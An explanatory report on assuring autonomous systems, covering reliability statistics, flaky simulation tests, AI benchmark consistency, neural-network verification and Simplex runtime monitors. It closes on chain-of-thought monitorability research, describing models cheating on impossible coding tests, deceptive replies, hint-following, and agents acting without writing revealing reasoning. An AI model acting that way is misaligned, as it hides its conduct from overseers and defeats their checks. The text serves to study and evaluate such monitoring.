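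Developers could measure the failure rate after each repair and extrapolate the trend, but they would still need time to find the remaining bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. Finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because a bug that rare almost never causes a failure.

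They found a partial exception for systems that receive few inputs, which can fail more often per input and still meet the same hourly requirement. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing is enough. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. Testers also need to decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

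Statistical testing can still support less demanding claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically, but some systems need no more than that. To show that the pavement robot loses its position at most once in 10,000 hours, the team needs 30,000 hours in which no robot loses its position. Ten robots could complete these in about four months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all of them. He warns that where it is possible, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

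### Updates and earlier evidence

The rule of three requires p to stay the same throughout the test, and an update can change it. Butler and Finelli treat each repair as the start of a new program with its own failure rate. If the team discards all evidence from earlier versions, its update schedule limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate. Twenty robots that each make 50 crossings a day complete 30,000 in a month. With a new version every month, even a perfect record can't support a better claim than one failure in 10,000 crossings. Fewer updates would allow a stronger claim, but the robots would operate with known faults for longer.

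Discarding all earlier test results after a change is usually too strict. If engineers change only the colour of the robot's lights, and the light software cannot affect the steering, last month's crossings remain good evidence. This is much harder to argue for a retrained network, since retraining can have side effects.

Developers can also reply that they never start from complete ignorance, because they have component tests, the previous version's record and their own knowledge of the design. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor states how strongly she believes a claim before the test and adjusts that belief as results arrive. But her conclusion may depend on small differences between tiny probabilities, and nobody's beliefs are that precise. With conservative Bayesian methods, she makes only one or two statements that she can defend. The analysis then uses the detailed beliefs that are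 least favourable to the system while still fitting those statements.

Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure, before any test drive, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable assumption consistent with that belief is that the rate is exactly a tenth if she is right, and only just above the human rate if she is wrong. The odds that she is right start at 9 to 1. Each mile without a death improves them slightly, because a car with the higher rate would have been more likely to kill someone. They reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, after about 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the ordinary rule.

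If she starts out only 50 per cent sure, however, she needs about 300 million miles, slightly more than under the ordinary rule. The reduction in miles comes entirely from her initial confidence, and Leveson's worry about confirmation bias applies to that confidence. A team that wants to launch can easily persuade itself that it is 90 per cent sure rather than 50. The method at least makes that number explicit, so an independent reviewer can ask what justifies it.

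### Choosing scenarios

A more common way around the limit is to create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously once in every 10,000 miles of ordinary driving. A thousand simulated cut-ins then test this danger as often as 10 million miles on the road would, without putting anyone at risk. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and scenario tests as supplements to road miles, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

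Engineers can write scenarios by hand, rebuild them from recorded traffic or generate them at random. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin used two of these approaches in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). For CARLA, a detailed open-source driving simulator, they took 220 ready-made routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. For MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they generated random roads from straights, bends, junctions and roundabouts. Testers can also feed the results back into the generator so that it searches for scenarios in which the car does worse. This finds faults efficiently, but it can't show how common they are, because the search favours scenarios that produce them.

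Coverage is the share of possible situations that the tests include, and its meaning depends on how engineers list the possibilities. If a scenario has ten settings, such as weather, lighting and traffic density, and each has five values, there are nearly 9.8 million combinations. At a minute each, one computer would need more than 18 years. Testers may instead cover every pair of values, which takes only a few dozen runs. Those runs would include rain with low sun, and low sun with a child near the kerb, but perhaps never all three together.

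*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) describes how these difficulties combine in CARLA. Much of its behaviour depends on interactions between settings, and runs take a long time. The same settings can produce different results, so testers have to repeat runs and have time to test even fewer combinations. CARLA also does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles appeared in the scene, so a tester who asked for twenty pedestrians may have approved the car after a test with only twelve.

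A more basic problem is that even full coverage includes only the scenarios someone listed. Suppose one crossing in 10,000 involves something unlisted, such as a horse or a collapsed awning, and the robot fails in half of those cases. It will then fail about once in 20,000 crossings, even if it handles every listed scenario perfectly. By the rule of three, the team would need to observe about 30,000 real crossings without an unlisted situation to show that such situations arise less than once in 10,000 crossings. Simulation greatly reduces the work of testing known dangers, but it can't replace these observations.

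The list of scenarios also goes out of date. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress that an autonomous system's surroundings can change abruptly. They conclude that assurance is useful only in the context for which engineers established it, and that developers should state what it does not guarantee. If a city introduces electric scooters, the previous year's list becomes incomplete, even though the robot and its software have not changed.

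### When the same test gives different results

A computer should be able to repeat a simulated scenario exactly, which would be a further advantage of simulated tests, but in practice it often doesn't. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it gives different results when nothing has changed.

A single run of a simulated driving test can miss failures that appear when the same test is repeated. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reports that when 128 CARLA scenarios were run ten times each with the same driving software, 31.3 per cent were potentially flaky, meaning that they might pass in one run and fail in another. In one scenario, the car met a red car at a four-way stop. It got through safely in one run, hit the red car in another, and got stuck in a third. In a fourth, it got stuck, tried to force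 its way out, and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

The 2026 study used a newer version of CARLA and the 220 ready-made routes, again with ten runs each. It found that 43.6 per cent of the scenarios were flaky, and nearly half of those had three or more outcomes. In 217 of the 220, the runs had diverged by the third set of sensor readings, so most of the variation probably began while CARLA was setting up the scene. Small differences can then grow. In one motorway scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead before cutting in and caused a severe collision. In other runs it stayed further back, and the test car had a milder collision and carried on.

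Osikowicz and colleagues counted two runs as different if they violated any safety requirement a different number of times. A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others is flaky by this definition, even though the car fails every time. The share of scenarios that switch between passing and failing may therefore be lower than 43.6 per cent. An earlier paper, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), reports that between 1 and 5 per cent of its tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure. The researchers removed these tests from their dataset, which makes sense when training a program to select tests, but a developer who did the same might discard the situations in which the car is closest to crashing.

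MetaDrive was far more consistent. None of its scenarios were flaky in the 2025 study, and only 3 of 1,000 were in the 2026 one. The two simulators ran different driving software on different roads, so this isn't a fair comparison of their quality. MetaDrive's scenarios also had no pedestrians or cyclists, so even consistent results don't show how the software would handle them on a real street.

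Repeating each test ten times is better than running it once, but it can still miss a fault. A car that crashes in 26 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing ten in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied five test set-ups across two simulators. They found that flaky tests, whose results vary between identical runs, were common and could significantly distort the results of automated testing. For example, a search program that mistakes a chance crash for a real weakness may spend hours exploring variations of a scenario that the car usually handles. The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests, to try to reduce the number of repeats needed.

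Another approach is to run each test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes prioritizing tests that have the same outcome in both, on the assumption that these are more reliable. This seems a good way to decide which failures to investigate first, but ignoring the rest is riskier because a real fault may appear only in the more realistic simulator. Two simulators can also agree because both leave out the same thing, such as glare on a wet road.

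Systems other than cars can also behave differently when testers repeat the same input. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) examines three of them. One makes dispatching decisions by randomised optimisation. Another is a mobile robot, whose runs vary with small delays in computation and communication. The third is a robot arm run by a model that turns images and instructions into movements and may choose different actions from the same starting position. Delta debugging cuts a failing test down to the smallest version that still fails, so that engineers can see the cause. If the failure comes and goes by chance, they may cut out the part that mattered, so flakiness makes failures harder to trace to their causes as well as harder to predict.

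Simulations could agree perfectly with one another and still fail to predict what the physical machine does. *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated driving tests, notes that drones behave differently in simulation than in the real world, and differently from one simulation to the next. A disagreement rate for drones would not apply to cars or pavement robots, because the rate depends on the machine, the simulator and the scenario. A team that relies on simulation therefore needs to repeat a sample of its own tests on the physical machine, including tests that the simulated version passed. Repeating only the failures would reveal false alarms but not dangers that the simulator missed.

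### Single-try and repeated-try scores for AI models

Developers usually test language models with fixed sets of questions and report the share that a model answers correctly on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, measured how consistently 18 models answer simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants with small changes, for example to names, word order or layout. The researchers ran every question six times and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 times out of 16.

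The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter 16-try measure, they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences between models on a single try became large ones on the 16-try measure. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the 16-try measure.

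GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on single tries. If its 16 tries at a question were independent, it would have only about a 70 per cent chance of getting them all right (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. A tester therefore learns little by asking this model the same question again, and more by asking a slightly different one, since failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed tries and the other three questions together for only 11, so a tester who used only those three would have greatly underestimated how often the models failed the fourth.

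Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed, and the other half from questions it failed only sometimes. To detect both kinds, a developer has to vary the questions and repeat them.

The exam does not measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because its creators kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. It also does not show that people are more consistent than models, because Kelly and colleagues did not give the human testers the variants or ask them to repeat the test. Individual testers working without tools answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is below the leading models' single-try scores.

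Testing can show where more computation helps. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its 16-try score on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but its score on vision questions rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. An office agent that reads scanned forms may therefore still misread them, even if its owner pays for more reasoning.

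### How errors add up over a long task

Kelly and colleagues tested single questions, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one job. If each step has the same chance e of going wrong, errors are independent and any error ruins the job, the chance of finishing k steps correctly is (1 − e)ᵏ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, an agent completes 10 steps correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only about 37 per cent. Completing 100 steps correctly 95 per cent of the time requires an error rate of no more than about 1 in 2,000.

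These assumptions are often false, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate an agent's chance of success. An agent that checks its work may notice a mistake and correct it, which makes success more likely than the formula predicts. But an early misunderstanding can make every later step more likely to go wrong.

Clustering also affects what a supervisor sees. Suppose the office agent handles 320 messages a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, an average of 3.2 mistakes a day. If the mistakes are independent, only about 4 per cent of days will have none. But if they all involve one unusual kind of message, such as invitations that cross time zones, the agent may work perfectly for weeks and then mishandle dozens in a single day before an international conference. The average is the same, but the weeks without mistakes have given the head of the research group reason to believe that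 she doesn't need to check the agent's work.

A test before release could give her a better idea of the error rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent mishandles at most one message in 10,000, someone would need to check about 30,000 replies and find no mistakes. At a minute each, this would take 500 hours. The agent could write the replies much faster than that, so most of the work in the test would be human checking.

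## What can be proved, and what a runtime monitor adds

Testers see only a sample of what a system can do. With formal verification, engineers use mathematics to cover every case. They need a precise description of the system and its surroundings, called a model, and a precise statement of what must always or never happen, called a property. In model checking, a program searches every state that the model can reach. In theorem proving, a program constructs a logical proof that the property holds in all of those states. If the property is false, a model checker usually returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in a violation.

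### A small proof about the delivery robot

Suppose the team wants to prove that the pavement robot always brakes when a person is within 2 metres. The team models the person's distance as one of 101 values (0 to 10 metres in 10-centimetre steps), the robot's speed as one of four values, and its location as either the pavement or a road crossing. This gives 101 × 4 × 2 = 808 states, which a computer can check in well under a second.

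The control software has two rules. The robot must brake if a person is within 2 metres. It must never brake on a crossing, because stopping in front of traffic is dangerous. The model checker finds a counterexample in which the rules conflict because the robot is on a crossing and a person is 1.9 metres ahead. The team gives the first rule priority, runs the check again and finds no violation in any of the 808 states.

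In the model so far, the software has the true distance, but in practice it receives only a sensor reading. The team therefore adds the reading as a separate quantity, with the same 101 values plus "nobody there", which raises the number of states to 82,416. If any reading can accompany any true distance, the property fails again. For example, a child can stand 1 metre away while the sensor reads "nobody there" and the robot keeps moving. No braking rule can prevent this, so the team has to assume something about the sensor, for example that it detects every person and is never wrong by more than 30 centimetres. Under that assumption, the proof succeeds once the team makes the robot brake at a reading of 2.3 metres.

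The team has now proved that the robot brakes for everyone within 2 metres if the sensor works as assumed. Evidence for that assumption has to come from tests, which have statistical limits. Sifakis and Harel call this "relative verification", because engineers verify the other parts of a system while assuming that the learned parts are correct. They consider it the best verification available for a system with both learned and other parts. But someone must first define what "correct" means for a learned part, and the definition would likely be a probability. If the detector misses one child in 10,000, the proof does not guarantee that the robot brakes for that child.

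### How the architecture limits the proof

Engineers can check a system's decisions exhaustively when they have written them as rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the June 2026 report of an international workshop, describes a trade-off between rules, which are often more transparent and easier to verify, and machine learning, which usually copes better with large, complicated tasks. One of its examples is Care-O-bot, a household robot that chooses its actions by high-level rules, so researchers could use model checking on its decisions. They also provided verification support for behaviours that users add.

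In a larger system, engineers can verify each part by a different method and connect the results. A guarantee about one part, such as a distance measurement correct to within 30 centimetres, becomes an assumption used to verify the next. But a set of verified machines can behave badly together. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that reach a four-way stop at the same time. Each obeys the right-of-way rule, and all four wait for one another indefinitely.

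The architecture matters just as much for the office agent. Its developers could add a rule, enforced outside the language model, that blocks any email to an external address unless the owner has approved it. They could verify that this rule holds for every message the model might write, but they could not verify "never send a message that would discourage a student" in the same way, because nobody can write that as a rule over addresses and permissions.

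For a learned component, engineers usually have to settle for a narrower proof that the output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated set. For example, a tiny network might take a number x between 1 and 2, calculate x − 1 and 2 − x, replace any negative result with zero, and add the two. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, but that bound is too loose. If she splits the inputs at x = 1.5, one term is at most 0.5 in each half and the other is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5.

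The output is always 1. The first bound was too loose because it allowed both terms to be large at once. Many verification tools use the same procedure on networks with thousands of such terms, and split the problem again wherever the bounds are too loose. Each round of splitting can double the number of pieces, so a tool may run out of time before reaching an answer.

### The aircraft networks that became the standard test

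ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which presented an early tool for verifying neural networks, ACAS Xu's developers had concentrated on storing the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Neural networks could replace the table and use much less memory, but certifying them was a new problem.

The test case consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each network receives five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores each of five possible pieces of advice. Researchers wrote ten properties for the networks. One forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

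*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) compares four verification methods on this property. Two of the networks satisfied it and two violated it, so engineers cannot assume that a proof for one network applies to a closely related one. The Reluplex tool found the two violations in about 2 and 4 seconds, but needed 231 and 366 seconds for the two proofs. A verifier can stop once it finds one counterexample, but it has to cover every case to prove the property.

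Researchers normally check 186 combinations of network and property. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools in this annual competition solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

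Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so passing or failing it does not determine whether two aircraft would collide. The next piece of advice may correct a failure, and a network that satisfies all ten properties could still guide an aircraft into a collision over several steps. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combines bounds on a network's output with a model of how aircraft move, then follows advice and movement together over time. The method verified the safety of two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. The proofs depend on the model of the aircraft as well as on the networks.

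### Neural-network verification in 2025 and 2026

The competition is growing. Eight teams entered in 2025 and worked on 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, where solving a problem means either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Almost a third of those problems came from one set with very small networks, so results for individual sets are more informative:

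| Problem set | Parameters per network | Question | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Does the advice to an aircraft obey the safety properties? | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Does a filter classify every variation of a sentence correctly? | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Does an indoor robot still recognise an object after a tiny camera movement? | 99 of 100 |
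| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Does an image keep its label after small changes? | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does an image keep its label after small changes? | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every problem for the largest network but only 62 per cent of those for a vision transformer about 2,000 times smaller. The type of calculation in the network and the range of inputs also matter.

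That range can be extremely small. MetaRoom includes camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, and a delivery robot's camera moves much further when a wheel crosses a crack in the pavement. In safeNLP, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the small filter that reads those numbers. The tools found errors in 662 of the 1,080 cases. The office agent's developers could perhaps verify a filter of this kind, but not the far larger language model that writes the emails.

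Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this often makes them less accurate. One set in the competition uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network trained to tolerate very slight changes to every pixel classified 83.5 per cent of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer was stable for 66.0 per cent. When the researchers allowed changes four times as large, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A delivery company would have to decide whether a stronger guarantee is worth more detection mistakes on ordinary images.

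Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Errors in proofs are especially hard to find. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks because no other tool produced a valid counterexample. Those proofs may well be correct, but ACT was wrong ten times on other problem sets.

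Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also be useful because AI now writes some of the verification tools. Vibecheck, which came a close second in 2026 and gave no incorrect answers, was built over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. A separate checker would let engineers trust Vibecheck's proofs without reading all of its code.

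### A trusted controller in reserve

Since nobody can yet prove that a complete camera-based robot is safe, engineers can instead leave the learned controller unverified and limit what it is able to do. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller, a simple trusted one and a runtime monitor that decides which of them is in charge:

1. The complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
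2. The monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the system safe afterwards.
3. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the trusted controller takes over.
4. Once the system is well within safe limits, the monitor may return control to the complex controller.

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller before recovery becomes impossible. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, in which the system breaks no safety rule, from recoverable ones, in which the trusted controller can keep it from breaking any. A robot moving at full speed towards a wall 20 centimetres away is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not in a recoverable one, because it cannot stop in time. Engineers usually set the switching point inside the recoverable region, to allow for how far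 the system could move before the next check.

For the pavement robot, suppose the trusted controller simply brakes. The monitor reads a laser sensor every 0.1 seconds (T), and the brakes need another 0.1 seconds to respond (r). The speed (v = 1.5 metres a second), the deceleration (a = 1.5 metres per second every second) and the margin (m = half a metre) are the same as in the safety case. The monitor must switch when the distance d to a standing person falls below

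vT + vr + v² ÷ 2a + m = 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.55 metres.

When the robot is 1.6 metres away, the monitor can wait, because at the next check the robot will be 1.45 metres away and will need 1.4 metres to stop with room to spare. When it is 1.5 metres away, waiting would leave 1.35 metres, which is too little, so the robot must brake immediately.

Allowing for a person who runs towards the robot at 2 metres a second adds 2.4 metres, which raises the switching distance to 3.95 metres. A robot that brakes whenever anyone is within four metres would hardly move on a busy pavement. If the robot travels at 0.5 metres a second, the distance falls to 1.75 metres, so the team can choose between a slower robot and one that keeps stopping.

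### Simplex on a real rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested a similar design on a small wheeled rover in the corridors of their laboratory. A neural network steered the rover, and the monitor used laser measurements to define three zones around it. The monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres a second in the outer zone and 1 metre a second in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover, and a human had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

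When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed several times, and the rover still reached the end of the course. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but there were too few to estimate how often it would fail.

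The researchers chose the zone boundaries by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. They made the side zones smaller than the front ones because the corridor was only about two metres wide and more cautious settings would have caused many unnecessary stops. They considered this safe because the network could not normally command a speed above 1 metre a second. The safety of the monitor's settings therefore depended partly on a limit in the network it was supposed to guard against.

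The monitor and the neural network ran on the same circuit board, in two virtual machines that a small supervising program kept apart. Sharing a board saves space and power, but a broken board would disable both. A nuclear inspection project in the workshop report uses the same model of rover but requires the safety system to be physically separate from the control system.

### What a monitor costs

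Monitors check so often that even a very low rate of false alarms causes many stops. At ten checks a second, the pavement robot's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one in 100,000 produces a false alarm, the robot stops needlessly about every 2.8 hours. A remote assistant responsible for 30 robots would deal with about 11 such stops an hour. The team could require two alarms in a row, which would remove most isolated errors, but the robot would react 0.1 seconds later and need another 15 centimetres to stop.

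A monitor can also miss a hazard, especially if it shares a sensor with the controller it checks. In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network and the monitor relied on the same laser to measure distances. If the laser beam passed through a glass door, both would treat the way ahead as clear. A second type of sensor would help, but it would have false alarms of its own.

Engineers also have to decide how much to calculate in advance, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the options. Formulas worked out beforehand take little computing time but can be overcautious, forcing the system to switch when it could safely have continued. More detailed calculations during operation can reduce this problem, but a small computer may not finish them in time. Some monitors also switch back and forth rapidly near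 the boundary. Nesti and colleagues prevented this in a second experiment, in which a neural network balanced a pendulum. Their monitor gave control back to the network only when the pendulum was much closer to upright than when the monitor had taken over.

The most basic requirement is a safe fallback. The pavement robot can usually stop safely, but not halfway over a crossing. An aircraft can't stop in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre of rolling and pulling up. Some designs hand control to a human, which works only if the person can take over in time. The office agent's fallback could be to leave an email in the drafts folder, but the monitor would have to act before the email is sent.

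Engineers don't always need to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. A system of this kind always keeps a backup plan that has passed a safety check, and adopts a new command only if a safe plan will still be available afterwards. The paper proves that the architecture is safe and applies it to groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers occasionally give unsafe commands. Engineers can therefore use a more capable fallback, but the proof still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

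### Proofs and monitors together: grasping space debris

One of the workshop report's case studies combines proofs and monitors on a robot that removes debris from orbit. The robot uses a camera to find a good place to grip a dead spacecraft, grabs it with an arm and pulls it closer. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) describe how they verified the software after it had been developed in other work.

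They began with two requirements. The robot must grasp the target and draw it closer, and it must not collide with the target. From these they derived 18 more. For example, the camera must stay at least half a metre from the target, and the gripper must apply a force of 180 newtons. They wrote each requirement in a restricted form of English that FRET, a NASA tool, translates into logic.

They used a program verifier, Dafny, to prove that the algorithm for choosing where to grip met its requirements. The original software was in Python, so they first rewrote the algorithm in Dafny's language. The proof therefore applies to the rewritten version, and someone still has to make sure that the Python program does the same thing. They generated runtime monitors for requirements that depend on events during operation.

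A proof is also only as useful as the property it establishes. One of the 20 requirements was that the software "shall generate several candidate grasping points". The formal version only requires the number of candidates to be zero or more, which any program satisfies. There may be a good reason, since some targets offer no suitable place to grip and a separate requirement covers that case. But a reader who saw only the English requirement and the word "verified" would expect more than the formal version guarantees.

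The team then injected faults to test the monitors. According to the workshop report, the monitors detected injected faults, and some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. A simulated gripper can apply exactly 180 newtons every time, while a real one has a maximum force and imperfect sensors. Neither the proof nor the simulation would reveal such a problem unless someone had included these limits in the model.

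This is encouraging but limited evidence that proofs, monitors and physical tests find different problems. Engineers can inject only faults they have thought of, and Farrell helped to organise the workshop that assessed the project. Farrell and colleagues say the work was easier because the software already consisted of separate modules. If a single network had turned camera images directly into arm movements, they could not have verified the algorithm for choosing a grip separately, because it would not have existed as a separate module.

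### Hybrid designs or end-to-end learning

Sifakis and Harel want engineers to build autonomous systems in such modules. In their hybrid design, learned components interpret the sensor data, while decisions come from explicit models and rules that engineers can analyse. They argue that an end-to-end system, which is trained to turn sensor data directly into commands, is hard to explain and that no rigorous method exists for validating it. In a car with the hybrid design, engineers could verify collision avoidance and overtaking separately, given stated assumptions about what the cameras detect.

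Some of the best arguments for end-to-end learning come from the same article. Sifakis and Harel accept that traditional rule-based engineering cannot cope with the complexity of open environments, and cite a study listing 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. They recommend organising decisions into three levels, for short-, medium- and long-term goals, but they are not sure that anyone has fully applied the best-known architecture of this kind beyond modest demonstrations. A hybrid system also loses information between its modules. The detector might pass on "pedestrian, standing, 4 metres away" and leave out that the pedestrian is looking at her phone. An end-to-end network can learn to use such details even if no engineer thought of them.

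A runtime monitor lets developers use an end-to-end network to drive and still enforce a few verified rules about distance and speed. This works well for dangers that a simple sensor can measure, provided the monitor doesn't depend on the network's own detections. It works less well for judgements such as whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, because the monitor would need its own learned component to make them.

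The hybrid design lets investigators trace a failure to a specific component, an advantage that a monitor does not provide. If a hybrid car hits a pedestrian, they can check whether the detector missed her or the planning software ignored a correct detection, so engineers know which part to repair. With an end-to-end network, investigators may be unable to tell which happened, even with a complete record of images and steering commands.

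## Experiments on how training changes what a model reveals and how it responds to being stopped

The language model in the office agent is also a single trained network, and engineers cannot identify a module in it that decides which meetings to decline. But most current models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It might include a line such as "this is a student asking at short notice, so I'll decline", which a supervisor or a second model could read before the email goes out. How developers trained the model largely determines whether the text contains anything this useful.

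### Why written reasoning is informative but incomplete

In pretraining, developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems by writing reasoning and then an answer. A program grades the answer, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that led to good grades. The grade normally doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so the model learns to write whatever helps it reach good answers.

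*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, gives two reasons why the text a model writes while reasoning can reveal what it is doing. First, the model sometimes needs the text to complete a calculation. Almost all leading models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. If a calculation has too many successive steps to fit into one pass through those layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, models often write things down out of habit, even when they could have worked them out silently.

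Monitoring an agent's written reasoning is more reliable when the agent has to write it to do the task, but only hard tasks require this. An agent that plans a complicated fraud would probably have to write down some of the plan. Turning down a student's request takes almost no reasoning, so the agent could do it repeatedly without writing anything informative.

A model's chain of thought can leave out steps and still be complete enough for an observer to follow. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any reader who knows this can follow the rest. The researchers therefore measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's relevant behaviour from its chain of thought or actions. They don't try to measure faithfulness, which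 is how accurately the text reflects the way the model reached its answer.

### OpenAI's monitorability score

The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour in question that a monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged. If a monitor flags 80 per cent of an agent's deceptive replies and leaves 90 per cent of its honest ones unflagged, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags half of all replies at random scores 0.25, and one that flags every reply scores 0.

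The score does not depend on how common the behaviour is, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to a supervisor's workload. If the office agent handles 320 messages a day and 1 per cent of its replies are deceptive, this monitor would catch two or three deceptive replies a day and raise about 32 false alarms.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes three types of evaluation. In outcome tests, the researchers can establish independently what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated. In process tests, the problem has only a few known solutions, and the monitor looks for one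 of them in the model's reasoning. In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the prompt and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.

Intervention tests need an adjusted score because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model guesses on a four-option question and picks D 25 per cent of the time, but picks D 85 per cent of the time when the prompt mentions that a professor favours it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71 per cent of the D answers, so a monitor that flags that many gets the maximum sensitivity score. But the model may have followed the hint in 80 per cent of runs and guessed in the rest. The hint would then have caused 94 per cent of the D answers, and a monitor with the maximum score could have missed a quarter of the answers the hint caused.

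### What the first tests found

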